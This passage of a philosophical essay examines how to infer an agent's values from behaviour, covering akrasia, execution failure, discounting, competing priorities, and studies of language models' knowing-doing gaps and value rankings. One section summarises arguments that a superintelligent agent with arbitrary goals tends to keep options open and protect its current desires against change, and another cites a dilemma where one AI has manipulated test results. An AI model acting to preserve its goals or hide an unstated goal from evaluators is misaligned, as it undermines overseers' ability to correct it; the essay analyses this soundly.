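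Kalis and Kaiser argue that even in the standard cases, the agent is irrational rather than the deed. People who don't act on a goal can therefore be irrational even if there is no moment at which they do the wrong thing. Someone who hasn't looked for a job today, for example, may look next week. If we have reason to think that someone has a goal, and she doesn't achieve it despite having the ability and the opportunity, she is failing to fit her means to her ends. This seems right, but it has to allow for time. A student who has meant to "sort something out" for two years has probably failed in this way, but it is too early to say that of one who hasn't visited for a week.

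It is harder to explain why we should credit her with the goal at all if she is unclear about it. Kalis and Kaiser answer that having a goal doesn't require being aware of it, and that other people can follow up the clues in what she says and does by asking her. Her answers have to do more than confirm or deny a suggestion. If the student's friend asks why she is low on Sundays and she starts talking about her grandmother's kitchen, the friend learns more than from a "yes" to "Do you miss her?" Kalis and Kaiser admit that in some cases there may be no clear fact about whether a person has the goal.

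### Limited and mistaken calculation

Shallow Green, the weak chess player from the first section, reaches a conclusion on every move and acts on it, but usually loses. *Goal-directedness* compares it with Deep Blue, a much stronger player that searches further ahead and is better at judging the positions it finds. An ideal player would rate a move by how much it improved the chance of winning across all the ways the game might go, while a simple one might just count the pieces.

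Suppose that every position allows 30 moves and that Shallow Green can examine 1,000 positions before it has to choose. Examining each of its own moves and each reply takes 30 + 900 = 930 positions, which is within the limit. Looking one full turn further takes about 838,000. If an opponent offers a bishop as bait, and taking it costs Shallow Green its queen on the following turn, Shallow Green will take the bishop because that is the best move its search can find. With a million positions per move, its search would find the loss, and it would leave the bishop alone.

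A chess player would be irrational if it saw that taking a bishop would lose its queen, ranked leaving the bishop above taking it, and took it anyway, because it would be acting against its own calculation. A player that took the bishop without seeing the loss would also lose its queen, but it would be following its calculation.

Philosophers disagree about whether a limit like Shallow Green's makes an agent less rational. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Christopher Cherniak's point about consistency. Contradictory beliefs seem irrational, but checking 140 independent beliefs for contradictions would mean going through about 1.4 × 10⁴² combinations, which would take a very fast supercomputer 20 billion years. Some philosophers keep perfect consistency as an ideal that people should approach as closely as they can, while others conclude that it is the wrong standard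 for creatures like us. On the first view, Shallow Green falls short of full rationality in every game. The second view fits better here, because on that view an agent is irrational only if it does worse than its resources allow, and a small search budget gives us no reason to doubt that Shallow Green is playing to win.

A slip is different because the agent could have got the answer right. Suppose the student finishes work at half past two and has a 40-minute drive. She would arrive at ten past three, but she miscalculates and gets ten past four, which is after visits end, so she goes home. From outside she looks like someone who lacks knowledge, because she acts on a false belief, but she had all the facts and only needed to check her sum.

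### Davidson's puzzle about akrasia

Now suppose she gets the sum right and concludes that, all things considered, visiting would be better than watching television. She then watches television, freely and on purpose. This is akrasia, or weakness of will: acting freely and intentionally against one's own judgement of what is best. Most people think they have done it. In his 1969 essay *How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?*, the philosopher Donald Davidson showed that it is hard to square with two plausible claims about action. Slightly simplified, his three principles are:

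1. *If an agent wants to do x more than y, and believes it is free to do either, then it will do x if it does either of them intentionally.*
2. *If an agent judges that it would be better to do x than y, then it wants to do x more than y.*
3. *There are akratic actions.*

The student judges that visiting would be better, so the second principle implies that she wants to visit more than she wants to watch television. The first principle then implies that she will visit if she does either thing intentionally. But she watches television intentionally, and according to the third principle, people sometimes do act this way.

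Socrates would have given up the third principle. Kalis and Kaiser point out that what looks like akrasia would then be mere behaviour and not action, which could affect whether we can hold people responsible for it. Watson's view that people can want something more strongly than they value it challenges the second principle. Davidson kept all three and argued that they only look inconsistent.

Davidson's solution is to distinguish conditional from unconditional judgements. When the student concludes that visiting is better "all things considered", she judges that it is better given the reasons she has gone through. It doesn't logically follow that visiting is better, full stop, just as rain may be likely given a falling barometer but not once we take other evidence into account. Davidson's second principle concerns only unconditional judgements. The akratic student judges that visiting is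 better given all her reasons, but her unconditional judgement favours television, and she acts on that. She doesn't contradict herself, but she breaks what Davidson calls the principle of continence, the rule that an agent should do what it judges best given all the available reasons.

This makes akrasia possible and explains why it is irrational. But it also commits Davidson to saying that the student judged unconditionally that watching television was better. She may deny this and say that she thinks visiting is simply better but is not going. Davidson must then say that she is wrong about her own mind. Anyone who believes her has to give up the second principle and accept that people can want most what they don't judge best. The frame in the first section allows this, since an unsound planner need not pick the option with the highest score.

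On either account, the akratic student's conduct makes some sense, because she is pursuing something she wants. But her failure to pursue what she judged more important needs explaining. Her judgement is good evidence that she holds the value, if she is sincere.

### When judgement stops moving a person

Michael Smith defends a weaker link between judgement and motivation. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he calls it the practicality requirement:

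*If an agent judges that it is right to do something in certain circumstances, then either it is motivated to do it in those circumstances or it is practically irrational.*

Smith's requirement is that a rational agent has some motivation to act on its judgment, whereas Davidson's second principle says that an agent wants most what it judges best. An irrational agent may have no such motivation. Smith argues from cases where people change their minds. Suppose the student thought it right to leave her grandmother in peace, but a friend persuades her that it is right to visit. If she is good and strong-willed, we expect her to start to feel some motivation to visit. Smith thinks the requirement explains this best. The rival explanation is that she has a general desire to do whatever is right, but he objects that she would then care about rightness and not directly about her grandmother.

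Michael Stocker's *Desiring the Bad* (1979) describes people who lose motivation while their evaluations stay the same. Kalis and Kaiser quote his list of causes, which includes tiredness, illness, despair and accidie, a medieval term for a spiritual sorrow and loss of care in monks. Stocker argues that someone may be less drawn to a good thing without thinking it any less good. David Velleman similarly complained that other philosophers had described only an earnest agent, who always pursues what seems good, and had left out disaffected people. A student in despair may think visiting her grandmother is as worthwhile as ever but feel no inclination to go.

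These cases count against the view that judging a thing good always brings some desire for it. They don't refute Smith, who can say that the student in despair is practically irrational. Many people in such cases also still have some motivation. Stocker writes of feeling "less and less motivated", and a student who feels a faint pull towards the care home has some desire to help there, which is all the first view requires.

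The difficult cases are those where motivation vanishes but "irrational" seems the wrong word. Suppose the student has had a high fever for three days. She still thinks it right to visit her grandmother once she can do so safely, but she can't summon any interest in that or anything else. It would be strange to accuse her of a failure of reason. Smith could reply that he means only that she doesn't respond as a fully rational agent would. The requirement then survives, but it amounts to little more than the claim that judgement moves people unless something interferes.

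Losing motivation therefore doesn't show that someone has lost a value. If the student's interest in visiting returns with her health, the fever probably suppressed it. If it never returns, her judgement that visiting is worthwhile is, on its own, weaker evidence that she cares, since people can keep judging something worthwhile out of habit or because others expect it.

### Intending without acting

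A person may also be motivated, form the right intention and still not act. In *On Not Getting Out of Bed*, Asarnow describes someone who wakes late, decides to get up at once, and lies there for a while before getting up. At every moment in between, she intends to get up now, believes that she intends to, and is able to. Asarnow calls this execution failure.

The woman who stays in bed intends to get up now, not just at some point in the next hour, as a procrastinator might. She hasn't forgotten her plan, and she isn't like a patient who tries to move a leg and discovers that it is paralysed. Asarnow adds that she isn't akratic, because she intends to do exactly what she thinks she ought to do. But this report defines akrasia by action rather than intention, so she is also akratic if she stays in bed on purpose.

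The case is a problem for Mentalism, the view that how rational people are depends only on what their minds are like. If two people wake with the same beliefs, desires and intentions, but one gets up and the other stays in bed, only the second seems irrational. Yet the obvious difference between them is where their bodies are. A Mentalist has to find a fault in the second person's mind, and she has none of the usual ones. Her intention to get up is stable and agrees with her judgement. She thinks of getting up as something she can do directly, so she hasn't neglected a means. She desires to stay in bed but doesn't intend to, and people often have desires that conflict with their intentions without being irrational.

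One could deny that people ever fail to do what they intend and are able to do. On this view, someone who intends to get up and doesn't was not really able to. Asarnow answers with the example of a driver who decides to pull away from a stop sign, notices a dog in the road, and drops the intention before the car moves. She was able to pull away, so being able to do something doesn't require that intending it always leads to doing it.

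John Broome argues instead that the person in bed has no intention to get up. On his view, an intention is a disposition to act, and people do what they are disposed to do unless something prevents them. Asarnow replies that the desire to stay in bed may be an inner mask on that disposition, preventing it from leading to action. He also points out that people sometimes have two intentions they can't both carry out. This is irrational but seems possible, and it couldn't happen if every intention led to action whenever the person was able to act.

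If execution failure is real, a Mentalist could propose that it is irrational to intend one thing while having a stronger desire for something incompatible. This proposal requires desires to have strengths that don't depend on which desire the agent acts on, because otherwise a desire's strength would be a fact about what the body did. Whether desires have such strengths is controversial. The proposal also requires that desires be open to rational criticism, which many philosophers deny.

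Another proposal is that because the person stays in bed intentionally, she must also intend to stay, so her two intentions clash. However, people seem to do some things intentionally without intending them. In Michael Bratman's example, a video game player intends to hit one of two targets and hits one intentionally, without having intended to hit that one in particular. Asarnow considers six solutions and finds none obviously the best.

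Whatever the solution, someone who lies in bed intending to get up and visit her grandmother has gone further towards acting on her value than someone who only judges that a visit would be good. But someone watching her lie there couldn't tell her from a granddaughter who doesn't care.

### Preferences that reverse as a reward comes near

An agent's preferences can also change simply because time passes. Suppose the student's grandmother has a birthday on Tuesday, and a visit that day is worth 10 to the student. She can go only if she finishes her coursework on Saturday. Saturday on the sofa is worth 4, but then she has to work on Tuesday. Suppose also that she marks down whatever she has to wait for, with the delay in days:

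*value = reward / (1 + delay)*

In a simple form of hyperbolic discounting, a reward loses most of its value over the first few days of delay and little after that. The psychiatrist George Ainslie used curves of this shape to explain why people give in to temptation.

| When she compares them | Saturday's rest | Tuesday's visit | What she prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, five days before | 4 / 6 = 0.67 | 10 / 9 = 1.11 | the visit |
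| Friday, one day before | 4 / 2 = 2 | 10 / 5 = 2 | neither |
| Saturday | 4 / 1 = 4 | 10 / 4 = 2.5 | rest |

She learns nothing during the week, and the rewards stay the same. Some kinds of impatience would not make her change her mind. If each day of delay took a fixed 20 per cent off the value, the visit would be worth 5.12 on Saturday against 4 for the rest, and 1.68 against 1.31 on the Monday before, which is 1.28 times as much on both days. A more impatient student might prefer the rest, but she would prefer it all week.

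Monday's preference may express what the student really values, and Saturday's may be an aberration. On Monday she ranks the two rewards as she would if neither involved any delay, 10 against 4. The further off both rewards are, the closer the ratio of their discounted values is to the true ratio of 2.5. If on Monday she asks a friend to come round on Saturday and make her work, that is further evidence that she sides with Monday's preference.

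But a preference formed in advance is not always the better one. On Monday she may forget how tired she will be after a week of classes, and a person who always followed plans made in advance would never rest. If she still thinks the following Wednesday that a quiet Saturday was worth a missed birthday, the case for Monday's preference is much weaker. The preference she would endorse with both outcomes clearly in mind, in something like Watson's cool moment, is a better guide than the one she formed first.

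We don't need to choose between her two preferences to decide whether she holds the value at all. The visit has a weight of 10 on both days, and on Saturday it still counts for 2.5, more than an afternoon's rest, which is worth 2. Both preferences express the same values at different distances in time. The reversal matters only if we want to know how much she cares.

If the student's judgement has changed along with her preference by Saturday, she does what she then thinks best and is not akratic. Richard Holton, whose view Kalis and Kaiser report, defines weakness of will as revising an intention without good reason. By his definition she is weak-willed if on Monday she intended to work on Saturday, whereas by Davidson's she is weak-willed only if she still judges on Saturday that she ought to work.

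### The knowing-doing gap in language models

Researchers have described something resembling akrasia in language models used to make decisions. A model may work out the right choice and then make a different one. This is usually called the knowing-doing gap.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested Google's 2024 model Gemma2 27B on 64 copies of a game with coloured buttons. Each button pays out random amounts around a fixed average, and the model had 50 presses to earn as much as it could. The researchers told it to follow a standard method that scores each button by adding its average payout so far to a bonus, which is larger the less often the model has pressed that button. An unpressed button has an infinite score. The model had to write out the scores and then press the highest-scoring button.

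In 87 per cent of the model's answers, the button that scored highest in its working was the right one. In those answers, the model pressed that button only 21 per cent of the time. It pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried 58 per cent of the time (64 per cent in the paper's introduction).

The sample answer that the paper prints shows a mistake in reasoning, although the result sounds like akrasia. The model gives blue a score of 1.17, green 1.47 and the untried buttons infinity, then concludes that green has the highest score and presses it. It acts on its conclusion, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the scores. Schmied and colleagues counted an answer as "knowing" if the scores pointed to the right button, whatever conclusion the model drew, so their measure can't distinguish a mistake in reasoning from a failure to act on a judgement. One answer doesn't show what happened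 in the rest, but they also found that the model did almost as well as the standard method when it had to try every button once at the start, which suggests that much of its trouble lay in handling untried options.

Smaller models also often failed to act on correct reasoning. *PaperGuide* (2026) used a similar test with three options. Qwen2.5-7B reasoned correctly in only 13.7 per cent of steps, and chose accordingly in 41.6 per cent of those. For a model trained to read research papers, the figures were 16.5 and 50.3 per cent. A random choice among three options would be right a third of the time, so correct reasoning seems to have had only a modest influence on what either model did.

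More recent models are better at working out what is going on, but this doesn't guarantee good decisions. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 each run a simulated import business for 26 weeks, 50 times. Problems such as a congested port or a failing supplier showed up only in noisy weekly figures. Each week the model had to write down what it thought was happening and place an order. They scored the results on a scale where 0 is the score of a simple rule that ignores all the warning signs, and 1 is the score of a statistical program that sees the same figures as the model.

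All four models identified 84 to 88 per cent of the hidden problems, usually within a week. Their decision scores ranged from 0.62 down to −0.23, and two of the four did worse than the rule that ignores the signs. In the runs with long-lasting problems, 34 to 43 per cent of the weeks that a model had diagnosed correctly still ended with the business out of stock. Deb and Krishnan warn that this is partly because those weeks were so bad. The two lowest-scoring models ran out of stock least often in correctly diagnosed weeks, but judging from their records, they seem to have spent more on protection than it was worth.

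A model that writes "the port is congested" has diagnosed a problem without judging how much to order. It may be acting on what it believes is best but be wrong about the costs. The statistical program also had the true probabilities of each problem, while the models had only a verbal description, so missing knowledge could still explain some of the shortfall.

Other studies look for knowledge inside the model by training a probe, a simple program that tries to read a fact from the model's internal activity. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, used probes on three models playing games with hidden information, such as a simplified poker. The probes usually read the hidden facts more accurately than the models reported them, and playing optimally on what the probes read would have raised payoffs in about 95 per cent of games. *Interpretability without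 actionability* (2026) reports that a probe separated dangerous medical cases from harmless ones almost perfectly, with a score of 98.2 per cent, while the model's written answers caught only 45.1 per cent of the dangerous ones. These two figures measure different things, so subtracting one from the other does not give the size of the gap between the model's internal information and its answers. A probe may also extract information from a model without the model having made the corresponding judgement.

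The nearest thing to akrasia appears in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which examines 3,194 decisions by the model gpt-oss-20b as it tried to fetch a key and reach a goal in a small maze. In three cases the paper describes, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction but chose that direction anyway. However, the researchers obtained these reports by questioning the model separately, so the reports may have played no part in its choices.

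Okcu and colleagues also estimated how much value the model lost by not taking the best action, given what a probe read from it. The average loss was 0.467 when the model had to answer at once and 0.268 when it could reason first. However, they had to infer what the model valued from its own choices, and their estimate predicted only 29.2 per cent of new choices among four directions before reasoning and 45.2 per cent after. They also found that the model's preferred move nearly always settled before it wrote down a decision, typically about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) earlier. The written conclusion may therefore report a choice the model has already made, in which case a mismatch between the conclusion and the choice would not show that the model acted against its judgement.

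"Akrasia" therefore seems the wrong word for most of these findings. The experiments mostly show correct scores, correct diagnoses or readable information followed by a poor choice, not an intentional action against a judgement of what is best. The gap described in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) is closer to a missing ability than to weakness of will. According to the book, a model can write out a correct procedure but not carry it out, and having another program run the procedure gets round the problem.

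It is also hard to determine what a model judges best. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compared the values that models endorse in the abstract with what they choose in particular situations. The two matched much more closely when models could give a neutral answer to the abstract questions. When models could also stay neutral about the particular situations, many did so constantly, and agreement fell to near zero or below. A clear case of akrasia would require a model to stably judge one option best while choosing, and then deliberately take another.

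*Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) discusses a related conflict between two beliefs, in which an agent believes something while also believing that its evidence doesn't justify it. Agolli imagines an AI agent that correctly finds a security flaw in some software. A reliable evaluator then warns, wrongly this time, that investigations like this one are usually defective. The agent accepts the warning but still believes the flaw exists. Agolli argues that this can show competence if whatever sustains the belief responds to signs of good reasoning that the agent can't use when it assesses itself.

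The same can be true of action. Suppose the student's aunt, who is usually right, tells her that visits exhaust her grandmother. The student concludes that she ought to stay away, but on Saturday she goes anyway, moved by something in her grandmother's voice on the telephone that she can't put into words. Her grandmother is delighted to see her. The student is akratic because she acted against her own judgement, but this time following her judgement would have kept her from acting on her value.

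## Competing priorities

In exam week the student knows the visiting hours, has a car and an open road, and does what she decides to do. She still spends Saturday revising, because her results matter more to her that day than visiting her grandmother. Unlike with the earlier impediments, there is nothing to fix, since a fully informed, able and rational agent with her values would also revise.

The student's choice is still open to criticism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* distinguishes what it would be coherent for an agent to do from what the agent ought to do. Her aunt may think that no exam should come before a grandmother of ninety. If the aunt is right, the student gives the exam too much weight, but her choice still follows from her priorities.

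### Reasons and verdicts

Philosophers call a reason *pro tanto* if it counts in favour of an option to some extent, even when other reasons outweigh it. An overall verdict is a judgement about what to do, all things considered. Every week, the student has a pro tanto reason to visit her grandmother, but some weeks her overall verdict is not to visit. If her grandmother were away, the student would have no reason to drive to the care home. In exam week she has as much reason to visit as ever, but a stronger reason to do something else. She is not weak-willed, because she acts on her overall verdict.

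Suppose now that an afternoon's visit is worth 6 to her, while an afternoon of study is worth 9 in exam week and 2 afterwards. She studies on the Saturday of exam week and visits on the Saturday after exams, although the visit is worth 6 on both days.

An observer who knows how much study is worth to a student each week can estimate how much she values visiting her grandmother without asking her. She skips the visit in exam week, when study is worth 9 to her, so the visit is worth at most 9. She visits after the exams, when study is worth 2, so the visit is worth at least 2. If during the term she visits when study is worth 5 and stops when it reaches 7, the visit is worth between 5 and 7. These numbers only measure the visit relative to study. She would make the same choices if both mattered twice as much to her, so an observer who overestimates how much she cares about exams will overestimate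 how much she cares about her grandmother by the same factor.

An outweighed value can also affect how an agent carries out the option that wins. Suppose the student could revise in the care home's lounge with her grandmother beside her, but would get only two thirds as much done. The afternoon would be worth 12 to her, 6 for the study and 6 for the company, compared with 9 at her desk. A student who didn't value the company would stay at home. So an observer who saw her revising in the lounge, even in exam week, could infer that the company is worth more than 3 to her.

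This arithmetic assumes that she considers both values. *Towards sub-agent dynamics and conflict*, a forum post, models preferences as smaller agents that compete for salience in a larger agent's thinking. In that model, the student might study because nothing brings her grandmother to mind, even on a Saturday when a visit would have outweighed studying. Her failure to visit would then be due to inattention rather than her priorities.

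### Four cases that look like being outweighed

An agent may rank one value strictly below another, so that no amount of the lower value makes up for any loss of the higher one. If the student ranks her grandmother's company below her results in this way, she will keep studying after the exams, when study is worth 2, and would do so even if it were worth 0.01. She will visit only when more study could not improve her results at all, and since another hour nearly always helps a little, she may never visit. Ordinary finite weights cannot produce this behaviour in every case, because a large enough gain in company would make up for a small enough loss in results.

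In *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal*, Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2015) describe agents using a logic based on ranked lists of preferences. In their example, Alice would most like to spend her Saturdays visiting John, then visiting her parents, then watching a film at home. She intends to visit her parents only if she believes she can't visit John. If John is always at home, she never visits her parents, although visiting them remains one of her desires in this logic.

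A value may also apply only under a condition. One student might care about being with her grandmother only when her grandmother is ill. While her grandmother is well, a visit has no value to her, so skipping one doesn't mean that study or anything else outweighed it. Governatori and colleagues handle such cases with rules that apply only when their premises hold. In one of their examples, Alice's rule is not to visit John when he is ill, or to keep the visit short if she does go. She hasn't seen him for a long time and prefers to go despite his illness. In their logic, it then follows that she has no desire to stay away. This leaves out a pro tanto reason, because his illness still counts against the visit and explains why she would keep it short.

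An agent may not act on a value because it is already satisfied. If the student's grandmother has just spent a week with the family, one more afternoon with her adds little. In the first section's terms, the weight on her company is unchanged, but *v*, the amount by which a visit would further that value, has fallen close to 0.

Finally, an agent may put off acting on a value while it gathers the means or information it needs. The student may work in a café every Saturday to save for a car so that she can visit every week from the summer.

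Lowering the value of the rival separates most of these cases:

| Why she doesn't visit | If study falls from 9 to 2 | What would lead to a visit |
|---|---|---|
| Outweighed | she visits | a rival worth less than 6 |
| Ranked strictly below her results | she studies | no way left to improve her results |
| Applies only when her grandmother is ill | she studies | her grandmother falls ill |
| Already satisfied | she studies | some weeks apart |
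| Deferred | she works in the café | enough money for a car |

### Why deferral is hard to read

Many different goals have the same first steps. A student who works in a café on Saturdays may be saving for a car to visit her grandmother or for a trip to Peru, and she would work the same shifts either way.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a wide range of goals would give an intelligent agent reason to protect itself, improve itself and acquire resources. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests this claim on Sia, an imaginary superintelligent agent whose desires are unknown. He represents her desires by a function that assigns a number to each way the world could be, and he treats that function as a random draw. He assumes that we expect no world to satisfy her better than another, that her satisfaction with a world is as likely to be above that expectation as below it by any given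 amount, and that we learn nothing about the rest from knowing how much she likes one world. He then asks which choices such desires would favour if Sia is perfectly rational.

Random desires are equally likely to favour either of two options. Gallow finds some biases when there are three or more options, or a series of choices. Sia, the agent with these random desires, is more likely to choose options that leave less to chance or give her more choices later. In many simple decisions, she is also more likely to keep her present desires than to change them.

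His game "Take or Wait?" shows why choices that keep options open reveal little. A different prize comes up each day, and Sia either takes it, which ends the game, or waits. Suppose there are five prizes, she knows the order, and her liking for each is an independent draw from the same bell curve. The first prize is her favourite one time in five, so she waits on the first day four times in five. Someone who sees her wait learns only that she prefers some later prize. The chance that her favourite is the fourth prize rises from 20 to 25 per cent. After three days of waiting, the fourth and fifth are still equally likely. An evaluator who watches an AI system collect information has the same difficulty if the system has a goal nobody has mentioned.

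However, gathering means first isn't always rational. Gallow notes that something can be useful to have but not worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him get what he wants, but he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take to get it. If Sia's only goal were to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to acquire resources would be irrational. Urgency therefore helps an observer judge whether an agent is deferring a value. A student who plans to save for ten years before first visiting a 90-year-old grandmother is probably not deferring that value, but a student who plans to save that long before visiting Peru could be.

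A preference for more choices can also conflict with a preference for safety. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which she faces the same choice again if she survives. Far more plans begin with roulette, so if her desires are random, she is more likely to favour it, other things being equal. But plans with many later choices may also be less predictable, which counts against them. In an online comment, Gallow wrote that he had no idea which of these two biases would be stronger in a particular decision.

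Deferring a value makes sense only if the agent will still hold it later. In a simple case Gallow describes, Sia can either keep her desires and choose freely between *a* and *b*, or change them so that she will choose *a*. If her liking for each of the three possible outcomes is an independent draw from the same bell curve, there is a two-in-three chance that the outcome she likes best is one in which she keeps her desires. An agent that defers acting on a desire therefore often has reason to protect that desire, whatever it is for. How the agent protects it may reveal more about what it is for. If the student keeps a photograph of her grandmother above the coffee machine, she is probably saving for something connected with her grandmother rather than for Peru.

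### Values that cannot be compared

So far, the student could always compare a visit with an afternoon of study. Raz (1997), in *Incommensurability and agency*, considers goods that aren't equally good even though neither is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls two things incomparable when no positive value relation, such as "better than", holds between them.

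Two options aren't necessarily equal just because an agent thinks neither is better. Suppose the student thinks neither a visit to the care home nor an afternoon of study is better, and then remembers that there will be cake at the care home. If the two had been equal, the cake would make the visit better, so if she still can't say which is better, they were not equal.

We can represent this by replacing the visit's single value of 6 with a range from 4 to 8. Studying is then clearly better in exam week, when it is worth 9, and visiting is clearly better afterwards, when studying is worth 2. When studying is worth 5 or 7, neither is better. Whichever she chooses then, her reasons don't explain why she chose it over the other. Raz uses such cases to argue that reasons alone can't fully explain what people choose, and that their will also influences the choice.

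Elson, in *What Does Incommensurability Tell Us About Agency?*, replies that if incommensurability is only vagueness, almost nothing substantial follows about agency. On this view, the student's case is like that of a man who is borderline bald, because there is no exact point at which a visit becomes better than an afternoon of study.

On either view, an observer who lowers the worth of study week by week may find no single point at which the student switches. There may instead be a range in which she studies one Saturday and visits the next without having changed her mind or made a mistake. Even if she studies every Saturday in that range, she may do so out of habit rather than because she thinks studying is better.

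### A value that never wins

Suppose that exams, then a job, then children give the student something worth more than 6 to do on every Saturday of her life. She may value her grandmother's company throughout and still never visit. But if her other options vary, something better is unlikely to come up every week for long. If each Saturday independently had a 90% chance of offering something better than a visit, the chance of a whole year without a visit would be about 4 in 1,000. After such a year, it is more likely that a visit is worth less than 6 to her, or that something better comes up more than 90% of the time.

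A harder case is a value so weak that anything the agent ever meets would outweigh it. Perhaps it must at least break ties. If two libraries suit the student equally well and one is opposite the care home, she will choose that one if her grandmother's company has any weight at all, because adding a positive amount to one of two equal scores makes it the higher. The same is true of a value ranked strictly below the others. But exact ties are rare, so the requirement has to concern what she would do in a tie, even if she never faces one. It also needs an exception for incomparable options. If neither of two careers is better, the fact that one would keep her slightly nearer her grandmother may not settle the choice, although she cares about it.

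Another suggestion is that an outweighed value must show as regret or as an attempt to make up for the loss. Requiring regret is too strict. A dog that leaves its dinner to follow its owner probably doesn't regret the dinner, and some people accept losses calmly. Regret is still good evidence that someone holds a value, though people can also be sorry for other reasons, such as what their mothers will say. The student may think she was right to revise and still be sorry about the missed afternoon, because her reason to visit didn't disappear when something outweighed it.

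Compensating for a missed visit is better evidence, because the student has to give something up to do it. Suppose a ten-minute call in exam week gives her a tenth of what a visit would and reduces the worth of her studying by 0.3. If a visit is worth 6 to her, the call is worth 0.6, so she should call. If she understands all this, chooses soundly and never calls, a visit is worth at most 3 to her. If she does call, her value has affected her actions even though she never visits.

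The student with the crowded Saturdays seems to value visiting her grandmother even if other priorities always win, because she would visit on the first free Saturday. It is much more plausible to deny that an agent holds a value if it wouldn't tip even an exact tie between comparable options and leads to no regret and no telephone calls. By the definition in the first section, an agent that holds a value gives it some weight, and here there is no sign of any. A defender of Schroeder's theory could still object if representations of her grandmother's company kept driving the student's learning. Otherwise, willingness to break a tie seems the best minimum requirement for holding a value, because it doesn't require any particular feelings.

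### Ranking a language model's values

Researchers have tried to rank the values of language models by making those values conflict. Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, drew 16 values, such as privacy, care and truthfulness, from principles that Anthropic and OpenAI publish for their models. They tested models on 3,000 written dilemmas, each with two possible actions and a list of the values supporting each. In one dilemma, an AI system discovers that another has manipulated its test results, but exposing the manipulation would halt trials that are helping terminally ill patients. When a model chose an action, the values supporting it scored a win over those supporting the other action. The researchers then converted wins and losses into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

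Privacy ranked first or second in all the leading models tested, while creativity, adaptability and learning ranked near the bottom. A low-ranked value usually lost to competing values, but it may still have had some weight.

Chiu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly which of two values was more important, using 1,200 questions. They compared the rankings from these answers with the rankings from the models' choices in the dilemmas, on a scale from 1 (identical) to −1 (reversed). GPT-4o scored −0.115 and Claude −0.318. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked directly and first in the dilemmas.

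Some of this mismatch may come from asking abstract questions. If someone asked the student whether her grandmother or her exams mattered more, she could reasonably say that it depends on the week. Consistent with this, *Mind the Gap* found that models' stated rankings matched their choices more closely when the models could answer the abstract questions neutrally. Between 48 and 100 per cent of each model's answers were then neutral, and leaving these out of the ranking raised the match for Llama 3.1 405B from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Instructing models to follow their own stated ranking didn't reliably make their choices match it.

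People's stated and enacted values don't match closely either. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models and 47 people a standard values questionnaire and a set of everyday dilemmas based on Reddit posts. The correlation between stated and enacted values was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. But in these dilemmas, as in those of Chiu and colleagues, "enacting" a value only meant picking an answer.

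In *Agent-ValueBench*, Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026) instead had 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, carry out 4,335 tasks in 394 simulated software environments. The task descriptions didn't mention the conflict between values. Another model scored each agent's actions against a list of behaviours typical of each value. On matching items, four models' actions showed strikingly different priorities from their multiple-choice answers. On a list of values from everyday life, privacy ranked in the bottom two for all 14 models. The two studies used different models and tasks and may define "privacy" differently, but a value's rank in one test can't be assumed to hold in another.

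To turn individual contests into a ranking, Dong and colleagues gave each value a strength *θ* and assumed that:

*chance that value v beats value u = θᵥ / (θᵥ + θᵤ)*

A value with strength 3 therefore beats one with strength 1 three times in four. With positive strengths, the formula can't represent a strict ranking, in which the lower value never wins. The strengths also depend on which conflicts the researchers include. The student's results would rank above her grandmother in a sample of exam weeks and below her in a sample of summers, even though the student's weights don't change.

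In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, 1,440 questions built on 12 conflicts between pairs of basic human values. A judge model rated how far each response reflected a value, using a six-point scale. Some versions of the prompt included a warning that delay would cause systemic failure and a demand for an immediate choice. Under this pressure, the relative priority of security rose in all ten models, by 0.58 points on average, and that of pleasure fell in all ten, by 0.47.

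Zhang and colleagues describe this as a redistribution of priorities. However, more security is at stake when a system is about to fail, so a model with fixed weights might respond the same way, just as the student studies more when exams approach. To test whether the weights had changed, experimenters could keep the pressure constant, vary how much each option would help security, and check whether the model switched at the same point as it did without pressure.

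## Inferring a value from behaviour alone

We know what the student values because we made her up, but her aunt has to infer it from her behaviour. The aunt sees her niece visit the care home on some Saturdays and not on others, and has to work out both how much her niece cares and what gets in her way. She will credit her niece with a value she lacks if she makes too many allowances for impediments, and miss a value her niece holds if she makes too few.

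Watching for longer helps only up to a point. If the aunt could see what her niece does in every possible situation, she would know her niece's policy, the full rule for what an agent does in each situation. Behaviour can't reveal anything beyond that. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even the whole policy doesn't determine an agent's values.

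This matters to someone who wants to help the student do better than she does alone, but not to someone who only wants to predict her, because the policy is enough for prediction. Christiano says in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* that such a helper has to separate the good part of human decisions from the bad part, and that an accurate model of the decisions doesn't show which part is which.

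### One policy, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function and a planner. The reward function *R* is a formal stand-in for her values, and gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner *P* turns the reward function into a policy. It covers more than the planner in the first section did, because it also absorbs any false beliefs she has. A planner and a reward function are compatible with a policy π if:

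*P*(*R*) = π

In words, someone with that planner and those values would do exactly what the observer sees.

The first result is that every reward function is compatible with every policy, given a suitable planner. If a planner *P* produces the policy π whatever reward function it receives, then *P*(*R*) = π for any *R*. Similarly, any planner that can produce a given policy will do so for some reward function. An observer therefore can't rule out any values from behaviour without already knowing something about the planner.

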